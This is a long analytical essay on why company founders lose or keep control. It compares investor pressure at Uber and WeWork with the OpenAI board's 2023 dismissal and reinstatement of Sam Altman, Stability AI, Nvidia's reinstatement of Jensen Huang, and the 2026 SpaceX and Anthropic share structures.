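Investors forced out Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann, although both seemed able to keep their jobs. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similar pressure restored a chief executive. The board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but Microsoft, other investors and the staff got him reinstated within five days. Around the same time, investors in Stability AI, a London startup, were trying to remove a founder who said he held most of the votes. In November 2026, the directors of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, took back Jensen Huang eleven days after he resigned.

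### A board that answered to no shareholders

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had bought rights to a limited share of the profits, but they could not vote for directors. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), but it had no seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Altman owned no shares and had no contract to name directors, so his legal position was far weaker than Kalanick's at Uber.

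The board had six members:

- Altman
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president
- Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

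More about the dismissal came out later, much of it under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Sutskever said he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had set out his concerns in a 52-page memo, which he sent only to the independent directors. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

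Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the dismissal.

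### Five days in November

The directors told Microsoft about the dismissal only shortly before they announced it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons, according to Courthouse News. He called the episode "amateur city." The directors lost support because they explained so little. Kalanick's investors had put their complaints in a letter to him, but OpenAI's employees had only one phrase to help them judge whether the directors were right.

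The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that would have let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm, at a valuation of about $86 billion. That was roughly three times its valuation in early 2023, so staff who had joined before then stood to make a great deal. Buyers were unlikely to pay that price for a company that had just lost its chief executive and president, and might not buy at all. This gave staff a financial reason to want the chief executive back, without anyone having to threaten them. SoftBank's offer gave Uber's shareholders a similar reason to want a settlement, but at Uber it worked against the former chief executive.

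Thrive and other investors pressed the directors to reinstate Altman. The investors had no votes, and a lawsuit would have been difficult because the directors' main duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Over the weekend Altman negotiated with the board about returning, but the talks failed. On Sunday night the directors named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had held the job for two days.

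Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. He testified that he had wanted to hire the two men and keep them from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI. Microsoft also offered jobs to all OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

On Monday the staff published a letter to the board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Murati and Sutskever, two of the people who had complained most about Altman. Sutskever wrote that day that he regretted his part in the dismissal. At the trial he said he had signed to save the company, Fortune (2026) reported.

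The job offers and the letter strengthened each other. A mass resignation is risky for people who have nowhere to go, and most employees could not have expected one rival to hire them all. Microsoft offered to do that. It also ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a license to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued their work there quickly.

### Why the directors gave way

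After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still favored the dismissal. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, and no shareholder could have replaced them.

The prospect of losing the company did not obviously require the directors to reverse their decision either, since their duty was to make AI benefit humanity rather than to make OpenAI succeed. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse, Toner reportedly replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The argument has some force if a collapse means a powerful AI developer closes and its researchers scatter, but it is much weaker if nearly all of them move together to a public company that no charity controls.

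Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" when the directors considered how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider. Her testimony is the best direct evidence that an investor's action influenced the board. Having voted for the dismissal, she had some interest in blaming its failure on a powerful outsider, but her explanation fits the order of events. The directors held out through a weekend of lobbying by investors and gave way the day after Microsoft's offer and the staff letter.

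Sutskever testified that during the crisis the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. The talks soon collapsed over what he called "practical obstacles," according to Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever said the other directors were more supportive of a merger than he was, and he remembered Toner suggesting it. Toner publicly denied suggesting it and said the other directors had not supported the idea. In either version, the board had no ready plan for running OpenAI without Altman.

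On the night of November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. In exchange for his return, Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, and he and Brockman initially stayed off the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale found that his behavior did not require his removal. Microsoft obtained a seat as a nonvoting observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

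Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer said that Microsoft was "instrumental" in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Both men had a legal reason to favor their version, because Musk's suit accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI abandon its mission. But Microsoft did not need to demand anything, since it stood to gain whether the staff stayed at OpenAI under Altman or followed him to Microsoft. California Insider reported that Nadella's main fear was that they would leave in large numbers. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed that danger and left OpenAI's directors with most of the risk.

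### OpenAI's structure today

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Investors now hold ordinary stock in the company, but the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. According to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), the Foundation holds 26% of the company as common stock, plus one special Class N share that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The share also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions," a phrase that OpenAI did not define in its articles of incorporation.

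| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's own directors | The Foundation, through the Class N share |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Whatever was left after investors received their capped profits | 26% of the stock |
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the stock at the time of the reorganization |
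| Investors' say over who directs the company | None | Almost none |

Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 groups that opposes the way OpenAI reorganized. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for an IPO, and the coalition asked the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed these risks in full. One of its objections is that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. That would be an extreme case of the gap between votes and ownership that critics of dual-class companies object to, although here a charity would hold the votes.

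Altman cannot use the Class N share to protect himself. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss him, it could install directors who would. In this respect OpenAI is unlike a company whose founder controls the votes and closer to Anthropic, whose trustees elect most of the directors.

OpenAI's investors could probably bring back a chief executive again, because in 2023 they did it without votes. A dismissal would still frighten employees, whose shares are worth far more than they were then, and rivals would still want to hire them. OpenAI also depends on outside funding. Bracy said it could be valued at up to $1 trillion at its IPO. A dismissal in the weeks before the IPO could make buyers refuse the shares, as they did at WeWork, which would hurt employees, investors and the company.

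The Foundation would lose money too. At a valuation of $1 trillion, its 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, so each 10% fall would cost it $26 billion it could have spent on charity. The 2023 board told itself that OpenAI's failure could be consistent with the mission. Directors overseeing a fortune that large would find this harder to believe, because they could do a lot of good with the money. If the Foundation sold its stake, as Bracy fears, it would be freer to stand up to investors, but it would also lose no money if it made a bad decision.

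When the new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, where they held most of the seats. Directors on both boards would have to act against a colleague, and in some cases against their own earlier decisions as directors of the company.

The Foundation might be more resistant to investors than the board of 2023 was. It can prepare better, having seen what happened when the earlier directors dismissed a popular chief executive with no public explanation, no lasting successor and no warning to their largest investor. It also now answers to a public authority. California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the reorganization only on binding conditions, including that the Foundation remain a genuine nonprofit, and he has confirmed to Bracy's coalition that he is investigating OpenAI. If the Foundation gave in to investors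 on a matter covered by those conditions, it would risk a legal fight with the state. But the conditions would be of little help in a dispute over whether the directors trust their chief executive, which is how the directors of 2023 described theirs.

### Stability AI: the investors' letter

Stability AI is the closest parallel to Uber among AI companies, because its investors wanted the founder out and could not vote him out. The company became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions and that anyone could download. Its founder and chief executive was Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager. Most of the detail about his fall comes from *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), which draws on interviews with 20 people, including investors and former employees, and on hundreds of pages of company documents.

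Coatue, a New York hedge fund, offered Mostaque terms within ten days of its first email. On September 19, 2022, Coatue and the venture firm Lightspeed led a $101 million investment that valued Stability at $1 billion. Smaller investors had valued it at $100 million weeks before. Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined the board, and Gaurav Gupta of Lightspeed became an observer.

By the end of January 2023, Viswanath had told the company to hire a new chief executive, according to a person familiar with the matter. The reason for his doubts is not known. Former employees said the company had no clear strategy. Mostaque attributed this to its being a young research business, a clash of cultures and his own poor choices of some managers. His investors wanted him to raise more money, and he met several firms, but none would invest at the price. Bloomberg reported that the target valuation was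 about $4 billion, though Mostaque disputes that anyone formally discussed a valuation. In June 2023 Forbes published allegations that he had exaggerated his credentials and the company's partnerships. He denied them, but an investor said the two of them spoke less after that.

Stability was also running short of cash. It was spending an estimated $8 million a month as of October 2023, according to Maginative's *Stability AI's CEO Emad Mostaque Resigns*. At that rate, the $101 million would have run out in less than 13 months, and that much time had already passed since Stability received it. The company had some revenue and had probably spent less at first, but it would soon need new money. Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by the cash position and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier.

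Both firms then gave up their places in the boardroom. Coatue left on October 5, 2023, because Intel's new investment in Stability had created a conflict of interest, according to one person familiar with the matter. Gupta gave up his observer role, and Bloomberg put this down to differences over the company's direction. On October 24 Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders with these demands:

- Mostaque should resign.
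- The company should negotiate a sale.
- It should disclose what it had paid Mostaque, his wife Zehra Qureshi, who had been an executive and a director, and two other executives.
- Directors who were not executives should approve future bonuses and payments.

Mostaque replied to the complaint about pay that the board had always approved such payments.

Coatue could not enforce any of this. Mostaque said he held a majority of the votes and controlled the board, and that there was no mechanism to remove him. No public document confirms his share of the votes, but the board's makeup is consistent with his account. Its other members were two of his executives and Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor.

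### Why Mostaque stayed for five months, and why he left

Kalanick resigned on the day he received his investors' letter, but Mostaque stayed for five months after Coatue sent its letter. One reason is that Coatue, unlike Benchmark, had little to offer in exchange for a resignation. By late November the press had Coatue's letter, and Fortune (2023) reported both the demand that Mostaque resign and Stability AI's early talks with possible buyers. By then, resigning could no longer spare him the bad publicity that Kalanick had resigned to avoid.

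He also raised money from Intel in 2023 and from Supermicro, a server maker, around the end of that year. An investor who refuses to fund the next round has power over a founder only while nobody else will fund it. Stability still did not raise enough to solve its problems. At its October rate of spending, it would have needed about $40 million between Coatue's letter and Mostaque's resignation.

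Meanwhile, Stability AI was losing staff. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that its vice presidents for product, engineering, research and development, and applied machine learning all left within a year. Robin Rombach, who led the team behind Stable Diffusion, also left, as did his fellow researchers Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz. Not all the departures came from the quarrel with Coatue. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, resigned over the company's use of copyrighted works for training. But Mathews and Garfinkle found that the leaked letter made it hard for the company to progress while competitors such as Midjourney and OpenAI kept improving their image generators.

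Mostaque resigned on March 23, 2024. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had spent a month thinking about leaving and wanted to work on decentralized AI, which no single company controls. "Nobody tells you how hard it is to be a CEO," he said, adding that others were better at expanding a business. He would not discuss his investors' campaign, except to say that he still controlled a majority of the shares. Joseph Jacks, an investor who sided with him, said that Coatue and Lightspeed had tried to kick him out of his own company.

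His account may be sincere, and it is consistent with what the investors did. They could not make him resign, but they could decline to invest more. By March he was running a company with little cash and without the researchers who had made it famous. His stake was also losing value, so he had less to protect by staying than Kalanick did. In June 2024, three months after he left, Stability announced a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, and new money from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed. Their decision to invest then suggests that he had been an obstacle to the funding, although new managers and a new plan probably mattered too.

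The delay hurt Stability. One of its investors told Mathews and Garfinkle that the staff departures and the break with its main backers would deter new investors even with Mostaque gone. Stability did attract new investors, but it never regained its early lead. Rombach and his two colleagues founded a rival, Black Forest Labs.

### Nvidia: the return of Jensen Huang

Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, but he did not have enough votes to protect his job. In March 2026 he owned about 3.58% of the shares, which carry one vote each (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*). The index fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock each owned more than 7%. Under the bylaws, the board could dismiss him at any time, for any reason. He resigned on November 12, 2026, after he admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for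 China. The board had already begun an independent investigation.

Investors had campaigned to keep Jensen Huang before he left Nvidia. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia investors rush to keep Jensen despite private disappointment* that several praised him in public while telling reporters in private that they were disappointed. They feared that his removal would hurt Nvidia and perhaps the whole market. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 10% on reports that the board was preparing to oust him, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia board weighs Huang’s future as shares tumble* (2026).

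The day after Jensen Huang resigned, the investment firms Altimeter and Atreides asked Nvidia's directors to consider his return. They had disclosed about $2.13 billion of Nvidia stock between them, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026). That is about 0.05% of the company, so they were relying on persuasion. More than 150,000 people, including Musk, signed an open letter demanding that the board bring Huang back. The organizers said that more than 7,500 of them worked at Nvidia, but nobody can verify the signatures, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026).

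The directors had heard all this when their chair said that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Days later, on November 23, they voted unanimously to reinstate him. In between, President Donald Trump had called for his reinstatement, and the administration had assured Nvidia that his return raised no national security concerns. Trump called his own intervention "very important," according to Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, and Nvidia confirmed in its announcement that the board had relied on advice from senior levels of the government. The timing suggests that the government's support mattered more than the investors' letter, though that support may only have given the directors a safe reason to do what shareholders already wanted.

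The stock opened 33% higher on the news, at $165.57, which added roughly $1 trillion to the value of Nvidia's approximately 24 billion shares. Any director who had opposed the return would have had to explain that sum to shareholders, who elect the board. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to in 2023, but they still gave way because they could not keep the staff. CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) reports that a governance expert saw a "lack of courage" in the Nvidia board's decision.

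Like Altman, Huang came back under more supervision than before. The investigation by independent directors continues, a new committee of independent directors will oversee export controls and national security, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

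## SpaceX and Anthropic, 2026: share sales that left founders in control

WeWork's founder gave up most of his extra votes in 2019 because too few outsiders would buy shares on his terms. In 2026, two companies that build AI models sold shares on terms at least as favorable to their founders. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June with Elon Musk holding more than 80% of the votes. Anthropic went public in November. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. There is no public evidence that either company gave up any founder control to sell its shares.

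### Musk's protection at SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, when Musk already controlled both companies. Anyone who wants a vote on xAI's management now needs votes in SpaceX.

SpaceX published its S-1 on May 20. It sold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and insiders kept Class B shares, which carry ten. Before the sale, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). After the sale, he can still win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), an AFP report, estimated his share of the votes at more than 82%, and Tian and Sonnenfeld estimated it at nearly 85%.

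Neumann could have done the same at WeWork, but his directors still had the legal power to dismiss him, which Musk's directors lack. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), only the holders of a majority of Class B shares, voting separately, can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle called such a vote "effectively a self-vote." In most dual-class companies, the board keeps at least a formal power to dismiss the founder (Miami Herald, *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*). The Delaware Court of Chancery once struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers themselves, but SpaceX is a Texas company, and its removal rule is in its charter.

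The Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, so Musk can choose those too as long as he has a majority of all the votes.

Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose the five directors elected by Class B shareholders. Class B shares become one-vote shares when their holder sells them, so the class shrinks as he sells, and other people own only 6.4% of it. Based on pre-IPO figures, he could sell about 93% of his Class B shares before losing his majority of the class. Those figures also imply that Class B made up about 46% of SpaceX's stock, so he could keep his job and choose most of the board with about 3% of the company. He would have lost his majority of the ordinary votes long before that.

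The charter sets no end date for the extra votes. Musk can also pass Class B shares to family members, and the shares keep their ten votes each. Neumann had planned something similar for his heirs but had to drop it in his first round of concessions.

Musk is less likely than Neumann was to lose control because of personal debt. Neumann had pledged high-vote shares for a $500 million credit line. At SpaceX, a ten-vote Class B share becomes a one-vote share when its holder pledges it, unless one of the charter's exceptions applies. This gives Musk a reason not to borrow against the shares that keep him in control, and a bank that seized pledged shares would usually get only one vote with each.

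### Limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals

Benchmark's threat to sue helped persuade Travis Kalanick to give way at Uber. SpaceX's bylaws make such a threat much weaker. Shareholders must take almost any dispute with the company or its directors to the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the case goes to arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up the right to a jury, and they cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX agrees.

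A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf, for instance over a deal that favored Musk, must own 3% of the shares, alone or together with others. That is $30 billion of stock for every $1 trillion that SpaceX is worth.

Publicity mattered to Kalanick as much as legal risk did. SpaceX has also limited publicity by requiring anyone who challenges an arbitration award in court to file the papers under seal as far as the law allows.

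Shareholder proposals face a similar obstacle. To submit one, a shareholder must have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The shareholders other than Musk together hold less than a quarter of the votes, so nobody can reach 67% without soliciting him.

SpaceX acknowledged in its filing that a court might refuse to enforce some of these rules. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* called the framework for lawsuits "novel and untested" and reported that lawyers were certain shareholders would challenge it. The ban on class actions could also leave SpaceX with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Even so, a successful challenge would only restore shareholders' ability to take their claims to court, without giving them a way to remove Musk.

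### The investors who objected

Pension officials criticized the plan in a letter before SpaceX published its S-1. Fortune (2026) found that the filing still included every provision they had objected to.

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, tried again on June 9. In the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk and the board, it asked SpaceX to:

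- give every share one vote, or at least end the extra votes within seven years of the IPO
- appoint a substantially independent board, with an independent chair or a strong lead independent director
- drop the rules on arbitration, juries and class actions
- meet the council and its members before the sale

The letter's signers included the comptrollers of New York State and New York City, a portfolio manager at California's teachers' pension fund, and the treasurers of Illinois, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut. They also objected to SpaceX's 2024 move from Delaware to Texas, because Texas lets companies restrict shareholders' rights more than Delaware does.

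The Danish fund AkademikerPension refused to buy SpaceX shares and denounced the company's "catastrophic governance structure" (Grice, 2026, *‘Novel and extreme’*). Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported a similar warning from SOC Investment Group.

SpaceX went public within days of the council's letter and kept the main terms. Law360 described the limits on lawsuits as part of the completed IPO, and Tian and Sonnenfeld's figure for Musk's votes is from July.

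The objectors' only strong threat was not to buy shares in an IPO that SpaceX expected to raise $75 billion, more than any before it, according to Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO*. The council weakened that threat by writing that it did not doubt SpaceX's "ability to attract capital." Enough buyers had stayed away from WeWork's IPO to stop it, but enough other investors wanted SpaceX's shares for its sale to go ahead.

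The protest also overstates how many investors would have stayed away because of governance alone. AkademikerPension called the shares "grossly overvalued", and SOC complained about the valuation too, so both might have stayed away even if every share had carried one vote.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public. They planned the change to protect themselves from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Private investors could have objected at that point, much as Benchmark could have blocked Kalanick's three extra board seats in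 2016.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), published on October 26, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of most votes, split among all Class A shares | Yes |
| F | A company of seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of most votes | None |
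| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no power, unlike OpenAI's Class N share, which gives a charity control of the board.

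The seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom the company has often called a co-founder, is not in the voting group.

The seven own a much smaller share of the company than of its votes. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. This implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, of which the seven own about 10%. If they vote together, their Class A shares add at least five percentage points to the 50.1%.

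With ordinary ten-vote shares, a 10% stake would have given Anthropic's founders only about 53% of the votes, and they would soon have lost that majority. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company, and they would then need more than 49 votes a share to keep a majority. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however little of the company they own and however many new shares Anthropic sells.

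Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with tiny stakes applies especially strongly here. With a 2% stake, the founders would bear two cents of every dollar that a bad decision cost shareholders. But they would have given the rest of their stock to causes they chose, so they might still care a good deal about the share price until those causes had sold it.

### When the founders' share stops working

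The founders can use the Class F share only if most of them agree on how to vote it. If they can't agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, so the public in effect decides.

If all seven vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least four votes, so this can happen only if some members abstain or have left the group. It could happen more easily with four members, who could split two against two.

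The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Dina reported that each founder can also confidentially name ranked successors. If successors count toward the three, the share could last much longer, and outsiders cannot tell who might vote it.

The Class T share has no expiry date. If the Class F share lapsed, Class A holders would decide most shareholder votes, but the trust would still elect most directors.

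### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

Amodei is easier to dismiss than Musk. A Delaware company's board usually decides who runs it, and the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. Those directors could replace him by voting together, and if they refused, the trustees could replace them. The founders elect only the remaining directors, so they could not install a new board to reinstate him, as Neumann could have done for himself at WeWork.

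The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested," which means that, unlike Kalanick, they would not lose money if the share price fell. None of the four made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

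Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders overrule the trustees if the employees side with them, presumably through the employees' Class E votes. Under an earlier arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees, and some observers worried about how much stock Amazon and Google held. Those two companies now hold non-voting shares.

OpenAI's employees had no votes when they helped bring back Sam Altman in 2023, so they relied on a letter. Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to support a chief executive whom the trust's directors had dismissed. The trust is therefore strongest when the founders disagree among themselves, or when the staff side with the trustees against them. If the founders and staff are united, it is hard to see how the trust could keep a dismissed chief executive out.

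### Where outsiders might find an opening

Public shareholders have almost no direct way to force founders out. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic wrote that these shareholders generally could not affect the outcome of any shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote." They can still apply pressure in several ways.

Anthropic's investors can lobby the trustees and directors, and would need to persuade only the few who can act. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI, so investors could argue that a chief executive was failing its mission and the people it affects as well as its shareholders. Uber's investors similarly argued that Kalanick had harmed customers, staff and shareholders.

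A split among the founders would help outsiders more than buying a large number of shares would. An activist who bought every Class A share the founders did not own would still have less than half of the votes. If the founders could not agree, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and a majority of Class A votes would be enough for the activist to win.

Amazon and Google have little to gain from selling to an activist. A Class N share generally becomes a one-vote share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, but the new votes count within the public's 49.9% and do not reduce the founders' majority. The two companies have more influence as suppliers of computing power to Anthropic. Microsoft held a similar position at OpenAI in 2023 and did not need votes to affect the outcome.

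Investors would most likely gain power over Anthropic's founders if the company ran short of money, although that looks distant. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. It took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. But it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and he expects it to need more. Its cash and the IPO proceeds would cover about a quarter of the $800 billion.

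The commitments fall due over years, and revenue will pay for part of them. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, predicted that Anthropic would spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic might have to borrow or sell much more stock, and buyers could then set conditions, as SoftBank did at WeWork.

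WeWork was weeks from running out of cash when its founder gave up his remaining votes. Anthropic has far more time, and it can cut some of its spending before it has to accept investors' terms.

### The price buyers paid

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Of the 980 million shares in the offering, Anthropic sold about 956 million and existing holders sold the rest, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees. The shares began trading on November 19.

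At $83 a share, with roughly 17 billion shares, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion. Buyers got around 6% of it, whereas WeWork would have had to sell 23% at a $10 billion valuation.

The terms of the Class F share did not stop Anthropic's sale, which it priced about three weeks after publishing them. WeWork's expected price, by contrast, collapsed after investors read about Neumann's power. Anthropic's price does not show that buyers approved of the founders' control, because some may have paid less than they would have for a company with equal votes.

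Musk and the founders of Anthropic sold shares in companies that investors badly wanted to own. Investors seem able to negotiate a founder's voting terms mainly when demand for the shares is weak.

### Shelter from pressure

Companies usually say that extra votes let founders pursue a long-term vision, as Fortune (2026) noted in a report on SpaceX's plans. Tian and Sonnenfeld point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to Google's founders, who used such votes to fund projects that took a decade to succeed. AI developers can make a similar argument. They spend heavily on computing years before the revenue arrives, and shareholders focused on quarterly results might cut that spending too early.

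Anthropic also defends its structure as fitting its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can more easily accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but they can also more easily take more risk than shareholders would like.

The Council of Institutional Investors argues that unequal votes entrench managers and reduce the company's value in the long run. On this view, the danger comes in later years, when the founder's judgment has declined or the business has changed and nobody can act on it. The seven-year limit that the council wanted at SpaceX would have protected the founder in the early years and then ended that protection.

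Shareholders have been accepting these structures more often. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has compiled figures on US IPOs that Lichtenberg reports:

| | Share with more than one class of stock |
|---|---|
| All IPOs, average over the previous four and a half decades | About 10% |
| All IPOs in 2025 | 41% |
| Technology IPOs in 2025 | 48% (15 of 31) |

Ritter also measured how technology companies that listed from 1980 onward performed in the three years after their IPOs. Those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the claim that extra votes harm shareholders, but it may only show that the strongest companies can insist on extra votes. Three years is also too short to test the council's argument about the long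 run.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, object to a different part of Anthropic's structure. Their paper, which Fortune (2026) described in June, examines companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Fortune counts only three for-profit companies that have done this: Ben & Jerry's, whose relationship with its parent Unilever ended in a bitter public dispute; OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman and then had to reinstate him; and Anthropic.

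Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed in different ways. Ben & Jerry's guardians faced a single powerful owner, Unilever, which could choose the company's managers. OpenAI's directors faced staff and investors who could take the business elsewhere. Anthropic has no parent company, and its trustees can replace most of the board, which would help them against an owner like Unilever. They are more exposed to the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors, because Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule them and could leave.

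## Why Kalanick and Neumann gave way, and how often founders do

Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann resigned while they still had legal means to resist, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI later did the same. Elon Musk and Anthropic's founders have kept their power. Sam Altman, who had little formal protection, lost his job and got it back within days with investors' support.

| Company | Formal control | Need for outside cash | Public scandal | Unity of investors | Lever used | Result | Price paid |
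|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Kalanick had 16% of the votes, could fill three board seats and relied on allies for four more | Low | Severe | Five firms with 40% of the votes; others objected later | Threat of a public campaign and a fraud suit | He resigned the same day | No payment; he kept his shares and a board seat |
| WeWork, 2019 | Neumann had a majority of the votes | Urgent | Conflicts of interest | No open split over his resignation | Refusal to buy shares, then SoftBank's rescue money | He resigned, then gave up his votes a month later | About $1.6 billion promised; he probably got $680 million to $780 million in cash, plus a $430 million loan |
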